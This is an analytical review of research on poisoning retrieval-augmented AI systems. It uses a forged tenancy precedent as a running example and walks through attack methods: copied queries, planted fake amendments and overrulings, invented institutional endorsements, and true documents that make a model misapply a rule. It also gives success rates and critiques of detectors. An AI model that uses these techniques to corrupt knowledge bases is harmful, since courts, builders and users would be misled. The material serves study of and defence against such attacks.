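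This is direct evidence that the retrieval condition is easy to meet in a legal collection, at least for an attacker who has the exact question. Xian and colleagues did not test whether a model would give a wrong legal answer, and they don't give the size of the legal collection. They tested reworded questions only for medicine, where the planted texts still usually reached the top two, although in the worst case the rate fell from 81% to 52%.

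They also propose a detector. It collects clean documents associated with the questions to be protected, measures how those documents' embeddings vary in each direction, and flags a new text whose embedding departs from that pattern. In nearly all their tests it caught almost every planted text, and it caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's. A tribunal would need to know in advance which questions to protect, and the planted texts were not written to evade the detector.

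### When the attacker doesn't know the question

The clerk in the deposit dispute can't copy the query in advance, because the tribunal's system will write it from a case file that doesn't exist yet. This protects the tribunal less if its queries are predictable. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions before retrieval, black-box success fell only to 87%, 93% and 79% on the three databases. Against an AI agent that writes its own searches, success fell further, to 72%, 58% and 52%.

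An attacker can also target all questions instead of a particular one. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) attacked a simple normative system, a military simulation they had designed themselves. An operator gives an order, the retriever finds the three most similar rules out of 60, and Meta's Llama 3.2 model decides what three drones, two ground vehicles and a robot should do at a set of gates. Twenty of the rules cover workflow, twenty are rules of engagement, and twenty describe the machines' capabilities.

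The attacker can add rules but cannot alter existing ones or see the operator's orders. The attacker does know the embedding model and the three categories. The planted rule aims at the average of the orders that operators are likely to give:

ē = (1/|Q|) × Σ φ(q)

where Q is the set of expected orders and φ(q) is the embedding of one of them. In practice Solanki and colleagues found the words that recur across all kinds of mission, such as the names of the machines and the vocabulary of gates and perimeters, and packed them into one rule. That rule sounds like routine advice on gate security but sends every machine to the north gate.

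They print the scores for two orders, with one planted rule in the database:

| Order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure all the gates | **Planted rule: 0.8436** | Keep at least one machine at each gate: 0.8315 | After an incident, check that the other gates are covered: 0.8215 |
| Unknown vehicle approaching the west gate | Respond to orders within 10 seconds: 0.8521 | Start the identification protocol for an unknown vehicle: 0.8390 | **Planted rule: 0.8310** |

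For the order to secure the gates, the planted rule ranks first, scoring only 0.0121 above the second rule and 0.0221 above the third. It scores lower for the order about the unknown vehicle, because that order has its own vocabulary and the database has a rule written for it. But the retriever passes along the top three rules, so the planted rule only needs to rank third to be included.

A single planted rule, 1.6% of the enlarged database, reached the model for 17 of 20 test orders. If rules were retrieved at random, it would reach the model for about one order in 20. With five planted rules, or 7.7% of the database, an average of 2.65 of the three rules the model received for each order were planted.

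An average is a good target only if the questions are similar. If two questions lie 30 degrees apart, a text halfway between them has a cosine of 0.97 with each. At 90 degrees the cosine is only 0.71, and a rule written for either question would probably score higher on that question. The military system is nearly ideal for the attacker, since 19 of the 20 test orders contain the word "gate" or "gates". A tribunal that hears only deposit disputes might be nearly as exposed. A general court would be much less exposed, because no single text is close to questions about both deposits and murder.

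The 85% figure is the share of missions in which at least one planted rule reached the model. Solanki and colleagues counted all of these missions as corrupted, whatever the model then did. When the operator said to secure all the gates, the planted rule ranked first, but the second rule contradicted it by telling the model to keep at least one machine at each gate. Llama 3.2 might have followed either, and Solanki and colleagues don't report which. In PoisonedRAG's terms, the study shows that the retrieval condition was met, but not whether the generation condition was.

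The database also held only sixty rules. A larger one would probably contain a closer match for each kind of order, so a planted text aimed at the average order would be retrieved less often.

### A detector for rules that fit everywhere

A rule that borrows vocabulary from all three categories ends up in the space between them, and Solanki and colleagues built their defence on this. For each candidate rule r, the detector finds the distance to the nearest genuine rule in each category c, and then compares the categories:

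d(r, c) = smallest value of 1 − similarity(r, e), over the rules e in category c

spread(r) = largest d(r, c) − smallest d(r, c)

A genuine rule should be close to its own category and far from at least one other, so its distances to the three categories should vary more than those of a planted rule, which is about equally far from all three. This spread was above 0.20 for all 60 genuine rules and below 0.15 for all 24 planted ones, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.17. A second detector learns a boundary around the genuine rules' embeddings and flags whatever falls outside it. If either detector flags a rule, the system permanently deletes it and moves the next clean rule up. Together, the detectors caught every planted rule with no false alarms and added about 7 milliseconds per mission.

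That perfect score deserves some suspicion because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the gap in the same 84 rules they then scored. The formula as it stands also counts each genuine rule as its own nearest neighbour in its category, at a distance of zero, which gives genuine rules an advantage over planted ones.

The boundary detector has a similar problem. Software first rescales each of an embedding's 768 numbers to a variance of 1, so the squared distance between two genuine rules averages about 2 × 768 = 1,536. With the paper's reported setting, the detector's measure of closeness is e to the power of −0.1 times that squared distance, or about e⁻¹⁵⁴, which is effectively zero. With these settings, hardly anything except the original 60 rules could count as inside the boundary.

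The spread test would probably fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works. The attacker could write the rule in the vocabulary of a single category. It would then be retrieved for fewer orders, but those might well be the ones that matter. Solanki and colleagues expect the boundary detector to catch such a rule, but leave testing this to future work. With their settings, the detector would probably flag the rule, along with every genuine rule that a commander adds after the system starts. Someone would have to retrain the detector for each new rule or loosen the boundary, and a looser boundary might also admit the attacker's rule.

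A list of approved rules would do much the same job more simply. The system already has one, because the AI judge that scores each mission compares the retrieved rules with a verified copy of the database. A new text that might be genuine is the hard case for any detector, but the detectors had already seen every genuine rule in the experiment.

### Guessing the questions

A more laborious approach is to predict the many ways people might ask about one subject. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) automates this for an attacker who can add one document, knows nothing about the target's retriever or model, and has never seen a user's question. The attacker chooses the subject by starting from a genuine public document and picking a fact in it to falsify.

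A language model first lists the document's main claims. It then plays six kinds of user, including a complete novice, a sceptical critic and an analyst who wants figures, and writes three questions from each about the targeted claim. Next it rewrites the document around the false claim and works some of the questions into the prose, because a question pasted at the top would give away the tampering.

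Up to 20 rounds of revision follow. In each round a substitute retriever scores how close the draft is to the invented questions, and a substitute model answers a question after reading both the genuine document and the draft. A judge model decides whether the draft misled it. Both scores count equally:

score = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × misleading

The language model compares its best draft with its worst, explains the difference in words, and uses that explanation to write six new candidates.

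Chen and colleagues optimised the planted documents with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a small public retriever. The target system used a different retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and GPT-4o mini wrote its answers from the top five texts. They ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections of non-legal texts. Their published success rates cover only the trials in which the target retrieved the planted document, so the last two columns here multiply those rates by the retrieval rate to give success over all trials.

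| Collection | Documents | MIRAGE: retrieved | MIRAGE: retrieved and misled the model | PoisonedRAG adapted to the same conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (BioASQ) | 40,100 | 75.7% | 59.3% | 39.2% |
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 2,110 | 99.7% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| News events (TiEBe) | 3,110 | 100% | 74.8% | 54.3% |

MIRAGE changed the answer in most trials with a single planted document and no access to the target system or its users. The adapted version of PoisonedRAG, which had to copy invented questions instead of real ones, did worse but still fairly well. On the news collection, its document was retrieved almost every time, yet its success rate was 20 points lower than MIRAGE's. Nearly all of MIRAGE's advantage there therefore came from its text being more convincing once retrieved.

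The attack's overall success rate fell considerably, to between 16% and 19% on all three collections, when a single document had to falsify every claim in its source. A forger is therefore more likely to succeed by falsifying one holding than by rewriting a whole area of law.

The clerk could use MIRAGE's method to forge a precedent by taking the real decision on scuffed paint, reversing its outcome, and adding the phrases that tenants, landlords and their lawyers would each use. The result would read like an ordinary decision. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the planted biomedical documents, it caught 2.6% of them. But legal questions often have several relevant authorities that support the same answer, and nobody has tested MIRAGE on a collection like that.

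### Database size and the number of places

A bigger database offers surprisingly little protection against an attacker who knows the question. Zou and colleagues repeated their black-box attack on a full copy of English Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages, and still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Xian and colleagues found similar rates in medical databases of 126,000, 301,000 and 2 million texts. (Many of their figures for the two larger databases are identical to two decimal places, which is odd enough to call for some caution.)

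A planted text competes only with the best genuine matches for its question. Adding a million decisions about shipping and patents would not change what is retrieved for a dispute about a deposit, but adding a thousand about worn paint might, if the attacker has to guess the query and some of those decisions match it more closely than the planted text does. The most vulnerable questions are probably those on which the tribunal has few precedents, whatever the total in its database.

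Planted texts may also be easier to retrieve when the question is longer. In PoisonedRAG's tests, false passages without a copied question filled 99% of the places on HotpotQA, 48% on Natural Questions and 36% on MS-MARCO. Chen and colleagues report that the questions in these sets average 105, 48 and 33 characters, respectively. A longer question contains more detail about its subject, so a text that answers it tends to share more with it. Three sets of questions are too few to prove that length matters, but if it does, a query drawn from a detailed case file might retrieve a false precedent on the same issue even if nothing was added to the precedent to aid retrieval.

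Raising k, the number of texts retrieved, has two opposite effects, which the published rates tend to obscure. It makes the planted text more likely to be retrieved, but it also brings in more genuine texts, which dilute the planted one. Chen and colleagues report that MIRAGE's success rate on biomedical papers fell from 78% to 63% as k rose from 5 to 20, but that again counts only the trials in which the target retrieved the planted document. Retrieval rose from 76% to 95% over the same range. Across all trials, the success rate stayed almost the same, at 59.3% with k = 5, 58.5% with k = 10 and 59.7% with k = 20.

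In PoisonedRAG's experiments, retrieving more texts (a larger k) weakened the attack, because the planted texts were already being retrieved and the extra places went to genuine ones. The black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions when k was 50 and about a tenth of the retrieved texts were planted.

### Keyword search, splitting and reranking

Most of these attacks were tested against a simple retriever that compares embeddings once. Many working systems add a keyword search, which gives rare words more weight. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 50 white-box attacks, in which a program adjusts the text to suit the embedding model. They succeeded 38% of the time against embeddings alone and never against a combination of embeddings and keywords. When the attacker optimised for both, the success rate rose to between 20% and 44%.

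Keyword search is a good defence against planted texts written by a program that searches for words to shift an embedding. The program does not select for words that a user would type, so the text's keyword score stays low. Keyword search is probably a poor defence against the cruder attack of copying the user's question into the text, because the copy contains every word of the query and should rank high in both keyword and embedding searches.

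*Semantic Chameleon* also reports no successes in 25 attempts on Wikipedia passages from FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking. Zou and colleagues had reached a 97% success rate on FEVER claims with five planted texts and a copied claim. The attacks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the failure of one kind of attack doesn't show that a collection is safe. Even if the true success rate were 10%, 25 attempts would all fail about one time in 14.

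*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks become much less effective when a system splits long documents into passages and then reranks the results, because their designers had assumed that the retriever handles whole documents in one step. If the words that attract the retriever land in one passage and the false holding in another, the retriever may return only the first. PoisonedRAG's short texts might survive splitting, but a full-length forged judgment is more vulnerable. The same paper presents an attack designed for both splitting and reranking, which consistently outperforms the existing ones.

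A reranker is a second model that reads the query and each candidate text together. It is slower than comparing embeddings, so systems use it only on the texts that the first search found. It can detect when a text repeats the question without sensibly answering it, which a comparison of two separate embeddings can easily miss. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports large drops in the success of existing attacks once a system has a reranker, even one trained only on harmless documents. It also describes an improvement that takes little extra computation, in which the system appends the user's question to every candidate before reranking so that a planted text no longer gains anything by containing it.

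*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) uses reranking to push planted texts down. It makes small random changes while scoring each pair of query and passage, and measures how much the retriever's internal response varies. The idea is that the response will tend to vary more for a text tuned to score well for one query than for a text that is simply about the subject. MIRAGE's documents seem harder to detect this way, because they are written in ordinary prose and target a range of questions.

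*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* also covers stronger attacks, including some by an attacker who knows the reranker's parameters. An attacker could plausibly know these, because rerankers are often small public models. An attacker who doesn't know which reranker the target uses can practise on a substitute, as Fan and colleagues did.

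## How a fabricated precedent changes the decision

To succeed, a planted decision must change the outcome as well as rank among the top-k retrieved texts. Under a strict doctrine of precedent, a single past case can change the outcome, and a formal model shows when. Language models follow no such doctrine, so only experiments can show what they do when a planted text contradicts genuine ones.

### When one past case binds another

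The philosopher John Horty, partly in work with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, described precedent in terms of factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. In his result model, a past case that one side won binds a new case that is at least as strong for that side. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, write this as two conditions on sets of factors. Take a past case p that a tenant won and a new case n. T stands for the factors in a case that favour the tenant, and L for those that favour the landlord. Then

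p binds n for the tenant if T(p) ⊆ T(n) and L(n) ⊆ L(p)

where A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B. The new case must have every factor that helped the tenant in the old one, and it may not have any factor for the landlord that the old one lacked. For a past case that the landlord won, T and L change places.

Here are two versions of the deposit dispute, with some details added. "Fresh paint" means the landlord painted just before the tenant moved in, and "repainting clause" means the tenant promised in the lease to repaint.

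| Case | Factors for the tenant | Factors for the landlord | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine past decision | light marks | fresh paint, repainting clause | Tenant won |
| Dispute A | light marks, long tenancy | fresh paint | Not yet decided |
| Dispute B | light marks, long tenancy | fresh paint, indoor smoking | Not yet decided |

The past decision binds dispute A because the tenant in A also left only light marks, and no new factor favors the landlord. It does not bind dispute B, where indoor smoking is a new factor in the landlord's favor, so the tribunal can decide B either way.

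Suppose the clerk now forges a past decision with exactly the factors of dispute B, in which the landlord won. Every set is a subset of itself, so both conditions hold, and this one forged case is enough to bind B for the landlord.

The forger doesn't need to know the dispute in advance, because a forged case binds more disputes the weaker its winner's position is. Suppose the invented landlord won on indoor smoking alone, even though light marks, a long tenancy and the lack of any record of the flat's condition at the start all favoured the tenant. That decision binds dispute B, along with every other dispute over indoor smoking in which the tenant has no favourable factor beyond those three.

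Someone who forges a precedent also writes the judge's reasoning. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out Horty's other model, the reason model, in which the judge names some of the winner's factors as sufficient to outweigh all of the loser's. A later case then needs only those named factors for the same side to win, provided it adds no new factors for the loser. The clerk could give the invented landlord a realistic set of favorable factors and still name indoor smoking as the only one that mattered.

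### What a consistency check can catch

A database is consistent if no stored case came out the opposite way from what another stored case required. Software could test this by comparing the cases in pairs. If F is a forged case that the landlord won, it conflicts with a genuine case g that a tenant won when

T(g) ⊆ T(F) and L(F) ⊆ L(g)

If F copies the factors of the new dispute n, these are exactly the conditions under which g binds n for the tenant. The check therefore exposes the forgery only if a genuine precedent already requires the tenant to win, and it gives no protection on questions that genuine precedents leave open. It would catch a forged precedent in which the landlord wins on the facts of dispute A, but not one on the facts of B. It would also miss the broader forgery about smoking, since smoking played no part in the genuine decision.

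Di Florio and colleagues also prove that if two past cases with opposite results both bind the same new case, those past cases already conflict with each other. So if the database passes the check with the forgery in it, no later dispute can expose the forgery by being bound to opposite results. A later decision might expose it if a judge who has never seen the forged case rules for a tenant who smoked. The check will then report a conflict, but the genuine ruling will look like the mistake because it came second.

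Real collections of cases are not fully consistent even without fabricated ones. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example about stolen trade secrets. In one case, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, although outsiders could reverse-engineer the product and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. In another, the plaintiff had taken the same measures, had disclosed nothing and had been deceived by the defendant, but lost. In a new case with all four factors, the first precedent requires a win for the plaintiff and the second requires a loss. A consistency check on a real database would flag pairs like this without identifying which case is false, if either is.

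Lawyers have rules for conflicting precedents, and the same paper puts those rules into a formal logic meant for checking software that predicts court decisions. The logic covers court rank, overruling, and decisions made *per incuriam*, in which the judges disregarded a precedent that bound them. Such decisions lose their binding force. If conflicting precedents remain, the later decision of the higher court prevails.

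These rules rely on each case's stated court and date, both of which a forger would choose. In Di Florio and colleagues' example from England and Wales, county courts bind nobody, so a forged county court decision would achieve nothing. A forged Court of Appeal decision that contradicted the Supreme Court would be *per incuriam*. But a forged Supreme Court decision with a recent date would overrule every contrary case on the point, because in the model that court can depart from its own decisions. The rules for resolving conflicts can therefore help a forger on a settled question.

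### Telling a model that the answer has changed

A claim that a newer authority has replaced an older one can work just as well on a language model, even though the model doesn't compare sets of factors. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a simple version called CorruptRAG, in which the attacker plants one text per question. The text repeats the question, describes the correct answer as outdated but still present in many sources, and presents the attacker's answer as the latest finding. The attack succeeded 84% to 98% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on the same three collections used to test PoisonedRAG. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, limited to one text per question, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time.

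Genuine texts retrieved alongside such a passage have much less influence on the model's answer, because the passage explains why they disagree with it. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini more correct texts, the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. A detector built to find instructions aimed at the model caught 95% of planted texts that contained instructions, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, which contain no instructions.

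*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that supports a false claim with an invented story. The attacker's language model first writes the accepted answer. It then invents events, such as a discovery or a policy change, that seem to have overturned that answer, and lists up to 15 institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. Finally, it combines all this in a paragraph of at most 220 words. One example passage states that although older cast lists named Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*, newly catalogued contracts give the part to Hugh Grant. If a model given only the passage doesn't repeat the false answer, the attacker revises the passage, up to twice.

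They planted one passage for each of 100 questions per collection and tested four small models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The last column counts a planted passage even if the attacker wrote it for a different question.

| Collection | Genuine passages in the database | Attack success | Questions with a planted passage in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% | 100% |
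| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% | 66% |

On MS-MARCO, the success rate is almost as high as the retrieval rate, so the attack nearly always succeeded when a planted passage reached the model. The success rate there seems to be lower mostly because planted passages were retrieved less often. The larger database contains more competing passages, and ToxicRAG's passages don't copy the question.

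These databases are tiny samples of collections of millions of texts. The one for Natural Questions had little more than one genuine passage per question, so little in it contradicted a planted passage. The figures are also unstable. When Lu and colleagues retested Llama 3 8B with what appear to be the same settings, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point drop is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack, which was at most 11 points, so it isn't clear that the elaborate story works better than simpler ones. Asking for 25 institutions instead of five made little difference.

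The legal equivalent of the ToxicRAG passage is a false claim that a higher court has overruled a case. In the forged decision, the clerk could acknowledge the ruling on scuffed paint, claim that an appeal court had since rejected it, and name several tribunals that now follow the new rule. If the retriever also returned the genuine ruling, it would match the forgery's description. Nobody has run this test on case law. The model might have learned the real history of a famous case in training, but probably nothing about the history of a local tribunal's case.

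Telling models to distrust any claim that the law has changed would not solve the problem, because courts do overrule cases. Lexis+ AI's error about abortion law came from missing a real change.

### One false text against several true ones

A forged precedent may also gain weight from the body that supposedly issued it. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an attack called AuthChain, which also plants one document per question. GPT-4 picks out what the question asks for, the people and things it mentions, and how they are related. It writes a passage that covers all of them and leads to the false answer, and a second prompt checks that nothing is missing. The attack then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date.

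The researchers used the full collections, with millions of texts, and retrieved the top five results for each question. Average success across six models was 87% on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions. The retriever returned the planted document for 91% to 98% of questions, so the size of the database again provided little protection.

Stronger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-4o gave the false answer 81% to 88% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 did so 74% to 90% of the time. The other models tested were GPT-4, Llama 3 in two sizes and DeepSeek-V3, all of which are now well behind the best available.

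A separate experiment explains part of this. Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, changed the answers in genuine documents to false ones, and mixed the altered documents with correct ones in different proportions. They then added institutions and dates to the false documents and repeated the test. Each cell gives the success rate before and after that addition.

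| Share of correct documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% → 71.7% | 41.1% → 55.4% | 17.9% → 55.5% |
| 67% | 14.5% → 52.1% | 16.2% → 40.2% | 7.6% → 43.5% |
| 75% | 7.6% → 47.0% | 16.8% → 42.9% | 2.5% → 46.1% |

GPT-4o was much better than GPT-3.5 at rejecting a false document that claimed no institutional support, especially when most of the other documents were correct. When the false document did claim institutional support, the two models did about equally badly in the last row. The models seem to have treated an institution's name as evidence, although anyone can add one to a document.

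The attack weakened in two other tests. After three rounds of conversation on the same subject, its success rate against GPT-3.5 fell to between 54% and 61%, perhaps because the earlier exchanges contained support for the correct answer. A defence called AstuteRAG, which compares the retrieved texts with what the model learned in training, cut the success rate to between 11% and 52%. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, 11%, on two of the three collections. With this defence, a model's knowledge does help, but only if it includes the right answer, and a tribunal's decisions may not have been in the training data.

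The same writing technique can help genuine documents. When Chang and colleagues rewrote correct documents to cover every element of the question, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 88.2%, even though three-quarters of the documents were false. A court might benefit similarly from opening each decision with a short statement of the facts, issue and holding, so that the retriever returns them together.

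### False amendments to building rules

The closest test of a normative system uses building regulations. In a November 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He attacked a system that answers questions from the UK government's Approved Documents, the official guidance on meeting building standards. A wrong answer can lead to a staircase too narrow for escape or a guardrail too low to prevent a fall.

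The system, LightRAG, searches passages in the usual way but also builds a graph. During indexing, a language model extracts things such as stairs and roof edges from every passage, records how they are related, and writes short descriptions of the things and their relationships. The answering model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, receives these descriptions along with up to 20 passages. He wrote 150 questions, most of them about a number, and registered predictions before the first attack.

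One of the attacks closely resembles a forged overruling. It used a fake 2026 amendment notice for each of three rules. One notice cut a maximum escape distance from 4.5 to 3.5 metres, another raised a minimum stair width from 800 to 900 millimetres, and the third lowered the height of guarding at roof edges from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. Only the last change made a building less safe. Each question was asked three times on each of two databases, and all 18 answers repeated the false value and said an amendment had replaced the old one. The genuine amendment booklets in the second database made no difference.

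The study's usual measure counted an attack as successful only if the answer included the false value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. By that measure, these attacks failed every time, because the answers about amendments kept the correct value but described it as superseded. The automatic scoring marked 10 of the 18 answers fully correct, although a builder who followed them would have used the wrong number. Three rules are too few to give a reliable success rate, but a test that only checks whether the right value appears in the answer will miss this kind of attack.

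He's main attack followed PoisonedRAG's black-box method, with the question copied in front of a false paragraph that looked like a regulation. These are the results for 150 questions, each asked three times:

| Planted passages per question | Answers with the false value and not the correct one | Answers without the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 37% |
| 3 | 16% | 48% |
| 5 | 24% | 61% |

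With five planted passages, 33 of the 150 questions failed in at least two of three attempts. Every answer cited a planted passage, even when there was only one, so retrieval was not the obstacle. Planting more passages raised their share of the cited references from about 22% to 42%. The attack also worked with the graph switched off, reducing accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71%.

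This is far below PoisonedRAG's success with five texts. In this experiment, He used a newer model, gave it up to 20 passages instead of five, and applied a stricter definition of success. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the experiment can't separate them. It also didn't test the main attacks on a larger database. The thesis mentions a student's reproduction of such an attack in which success fell as the database grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. PoisonedRAG's high success on all of Wikipedia shows that this doesn't always happen.

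The researcher also attacked the system through its graph. He chose something that appears in several parts of the regulations, such as a type of stair, and planted passages claiming that a different rule applied to it. These passages didn't copy the question. The attack succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions, compared with 33 for the text attack. He had predicted that the graph attack would work better, because one altered relation can affect many questions.

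The model gave little warning that anything was wrong. In a later test, He asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. On the clean database, 91% of the answers with the top rating were correct. On a database where half the questions were under attack, that fell to 62%, and the model still gave the top rating to three-quarters of its answers.

### A defence that mostly refused to answer

Yingyan He proposed a three-part defence and tested every combination of the parts against the graph attack. The retrieval filter ranks passages partly by whether they come from a list of approved documents, and checks each file against a stored hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. The graph check compares numerical claims with a table of 145 official values and removes contradictions. The answer check uses a small language model to test whether the cited evidence supports each sentence,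 and withholds the answer if it can't confirm every sentence.

| Defence | Attack success | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% |
| Retrieval filter | 2% | 0% | 86% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% |

These figures cover 72 attacked questions, and the last column counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The full defence reduced attack success to zero, but it gave fewer correct answers than the system with no defence. Every combination that included the answer check also lost 58 to 74 percentage points of accuracy on questions that weren't attacked. LightRAG's citations identify whole files, so the checker had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. It never found a contradiction and reported only that it couldn't confirm the answer.

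The graph check had almost no effect because the attack made false claims about which rule applied, and a table of correct numbers can't refute those. The table also covered only about half the questions.

Most of the protection came from the retrieval filter, which did not judge whether passages were true. It kept every planted passage out of the model's prompt because none was on the approved list. The main version caused no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, but a variant with a different graph search lost 32 points. Attackers who knew how the defence worked did no better than the others, but that test is not very informative because the filter had removed their passages too. The defence was never tested against the more successful text attack.

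The attack still succeeded in a few answers that cited no planted passage. For two such questions, the captured input to the model contained the false claim in the graph's descriptions. LightRAG had written these descriptions during indexing, combining material from several sources without recording which source each part came from. The filter works on passages, so it never examined the descriptions.

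He found the same gap with a genuine document, a 2026 amendment that was missing from the approved list. The filter should have excluded the amendment and, with it, the answers to 20 questions that depended on it. The system still answered 17 of them correctly, compared with three when the amendment was absent from the database. For 14 of the 16 questions where He could trace the wording, it had reached the model through the graph.

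He therefore recommends approving documents before the system indexes them and requiring each answer to state the rule's edition and effective date. The tested system couldn't yet do this reliably. Even without an attack, it failed to name the correct source document on both questions that asked for it, and on the larger databases it presented a rule that had not yet taken effect as current in one of five questions.

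## Genuine rules applied outside their scope

An approved list, like the one in the building-regulations study, keeps forged rules away from the model, but it can't help when a genuine, correctly copied rule on the list was written for a different kind of case. In the deposit dispute, the redecoration rule for shops and offices ranked second for a question about a home, though nobody had put it there to mislead. Fan and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause this kind of mistake with documents that contain no false statements.

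### An exception taken for the rule

Their main example concerns software licences for Android, Google's phone operating system. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Contributor license agreements and headers*, most Android software carries the Apache 2.0 licence, but there are exceptions, such as patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the system, which carry the GPLv2 licence.

A user asks which licence covers most Android software, and the system correctly answers Apache 2.0. An attacker then adds two accurate documents. One describes the GPLv2 exception and states that it applies only to kernel patches. The other explains that Android's kernels add Android-specific patches to Linux and provide the layer the platform runs on. Neither document claims that GPLv2 covers most of Android, but the system now answers GPLv2.

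The legal equivalent might look like this untested example, which uses imaginary law. Landlords must pay for ordinary wear, but a tenant who has painted the walls a different colour must pay to restore them. Someone who favours landlords adds two documents to the tribunal's database. One quotes the exception in full, including its condition, and the other accurately states that landlords claim repainting costs more often than any other cost. The tenant in the dispute only scuffed the walls. The model might still draft a decision that the tenant must pay, citing the exception word for word. A judge who looked up the citation would find a real provision, still in force, under which tenants pay for repainting.

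The same two documents would support the right decision if a tenant had painted the bedroom black. A checker that examines only the documents must treat them the same way in both disputes. If it accepts them, it allows the misuse, and if it removes them, the system loses a rule it needs for the black bedroom.

This is why Fan and colleagues' test of applicability compares the rule's scope with the task. If r is the rule, T the task, F the facts in the retrieved texts and t the attacker's answer, then

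r(F) = t does not imply Applicable(r, T)

The GPLv2 rule, combined with true facts about the kernel, produces the answer "GPLv2", but this doesn't establish that the rule governs a question about Android as a whole. An attack of this kind has to meet five conditions:

1. Every claim in the inserted documents has support within its stated scope, and none directly gives the attacker's answer to the question.
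2. The genuine evidence for the right answer is still among the retrieved texts.
3. The model can see both the rule and its scope.
4. The rule does not apply to the question.
5. The retrieved texts lead the model to the attacker's answer.

These conditions make the test demanding, because the model has everything it needs to answer correctly. The rule must also be genuine. Of the 273 rules in the experiments, 181 came from sources anyone could check, and 92 belonged to services the attacker was entitled to run. For example, a landlords' association could truthfully publish a code of conduct for its own members, and a tribunal's system might then apply it to a landlord who never joined.

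### How often the attack worked

Fan and colleagues built the documents with a set of AI agents called LENS. The agents first choose a rule and write down its scope, a correct use, the intended misuse, and the condition that would make the misuse legitimate. In the Android example, the condition is that the question concerns kernel patches. The agents then divide the rule and the connecting facts among two or three documents and test them on a substitute retriever and model. If the substitute still answers correctly, the agents strengthen the link between the rule and the facts without changing the rule's stated scope. If no revision works, they look for another rule.

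The researchers took 1,000 general questions from each of four public sets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Natural Questions. The three target models (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) had all answered these questions correctly without an attack. Each model then answered 20 times per attempt.

Fan and colleagues' target-error rate, the average share of answers that matched the attacker's target, was 47.1% over the 4,000 attempts. An attempt counts as zero if LENS produced no documents, which happened 31% of the time. When LENS did produce documents, the rate was about 68%. The rate barely differed between the three models but varied more between question sets, from 34.3% on Natural Questions to 57.1% on MuSiQue. This may be because MuSiQue's questions require a model to combine facts from several texts, which creates more chances to apply a rule where it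 doesn't belong.

LENS might have succeeded partly by breaking its own rules and including false or unsupported claims. To test this, the researchers chose a separate set of 240 attempts in advance and had independent auditors check the documents. The success rate for these attempts was 47.2%, but it fell to 36.1% when only answers based on documents that passed the audit were counted. Nearly a quarter of the apparent success therefore came from documents that failed the audit, but the rest did not depend on false statements.

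False text is still the easier option for an attacker who can get it into the database. In the same pipeline, a single PoisonedRAG document produced the attacker's answer 67.3% of the time. True documents are useful to an attacker mainly when someone checks the facts. Merging or splitting them changed their success rate by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Another experiment tested whether the same documents can be both useful and misleading. For 240 sets of documents, Fan and colleagues paired the original question with one that the rule does govern. The documents raised the rate at which models gave the attacker's answer to the original question from 1.2% to 70.8%, while neutral text of the same length raised it only to 1.9%. With the same documents, the models answered the questions within the rule's scope correctly 84.7% of the time.

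### Judging a limit and respecting it

Fan and colleagues took each response that matched the attacker's target and directly asked the model that had produced it whether the rule applied to the question. In 76.2% of these cases, the model correctly answered that it didn't.

When asked directly, the models were also fairly good at recognising rules that did apply. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on applicable and inapplicable rules, was between 82% and 85%. Asking whether a rule really applies may incline a model to say no, but a model that always said no would have scored 50%.

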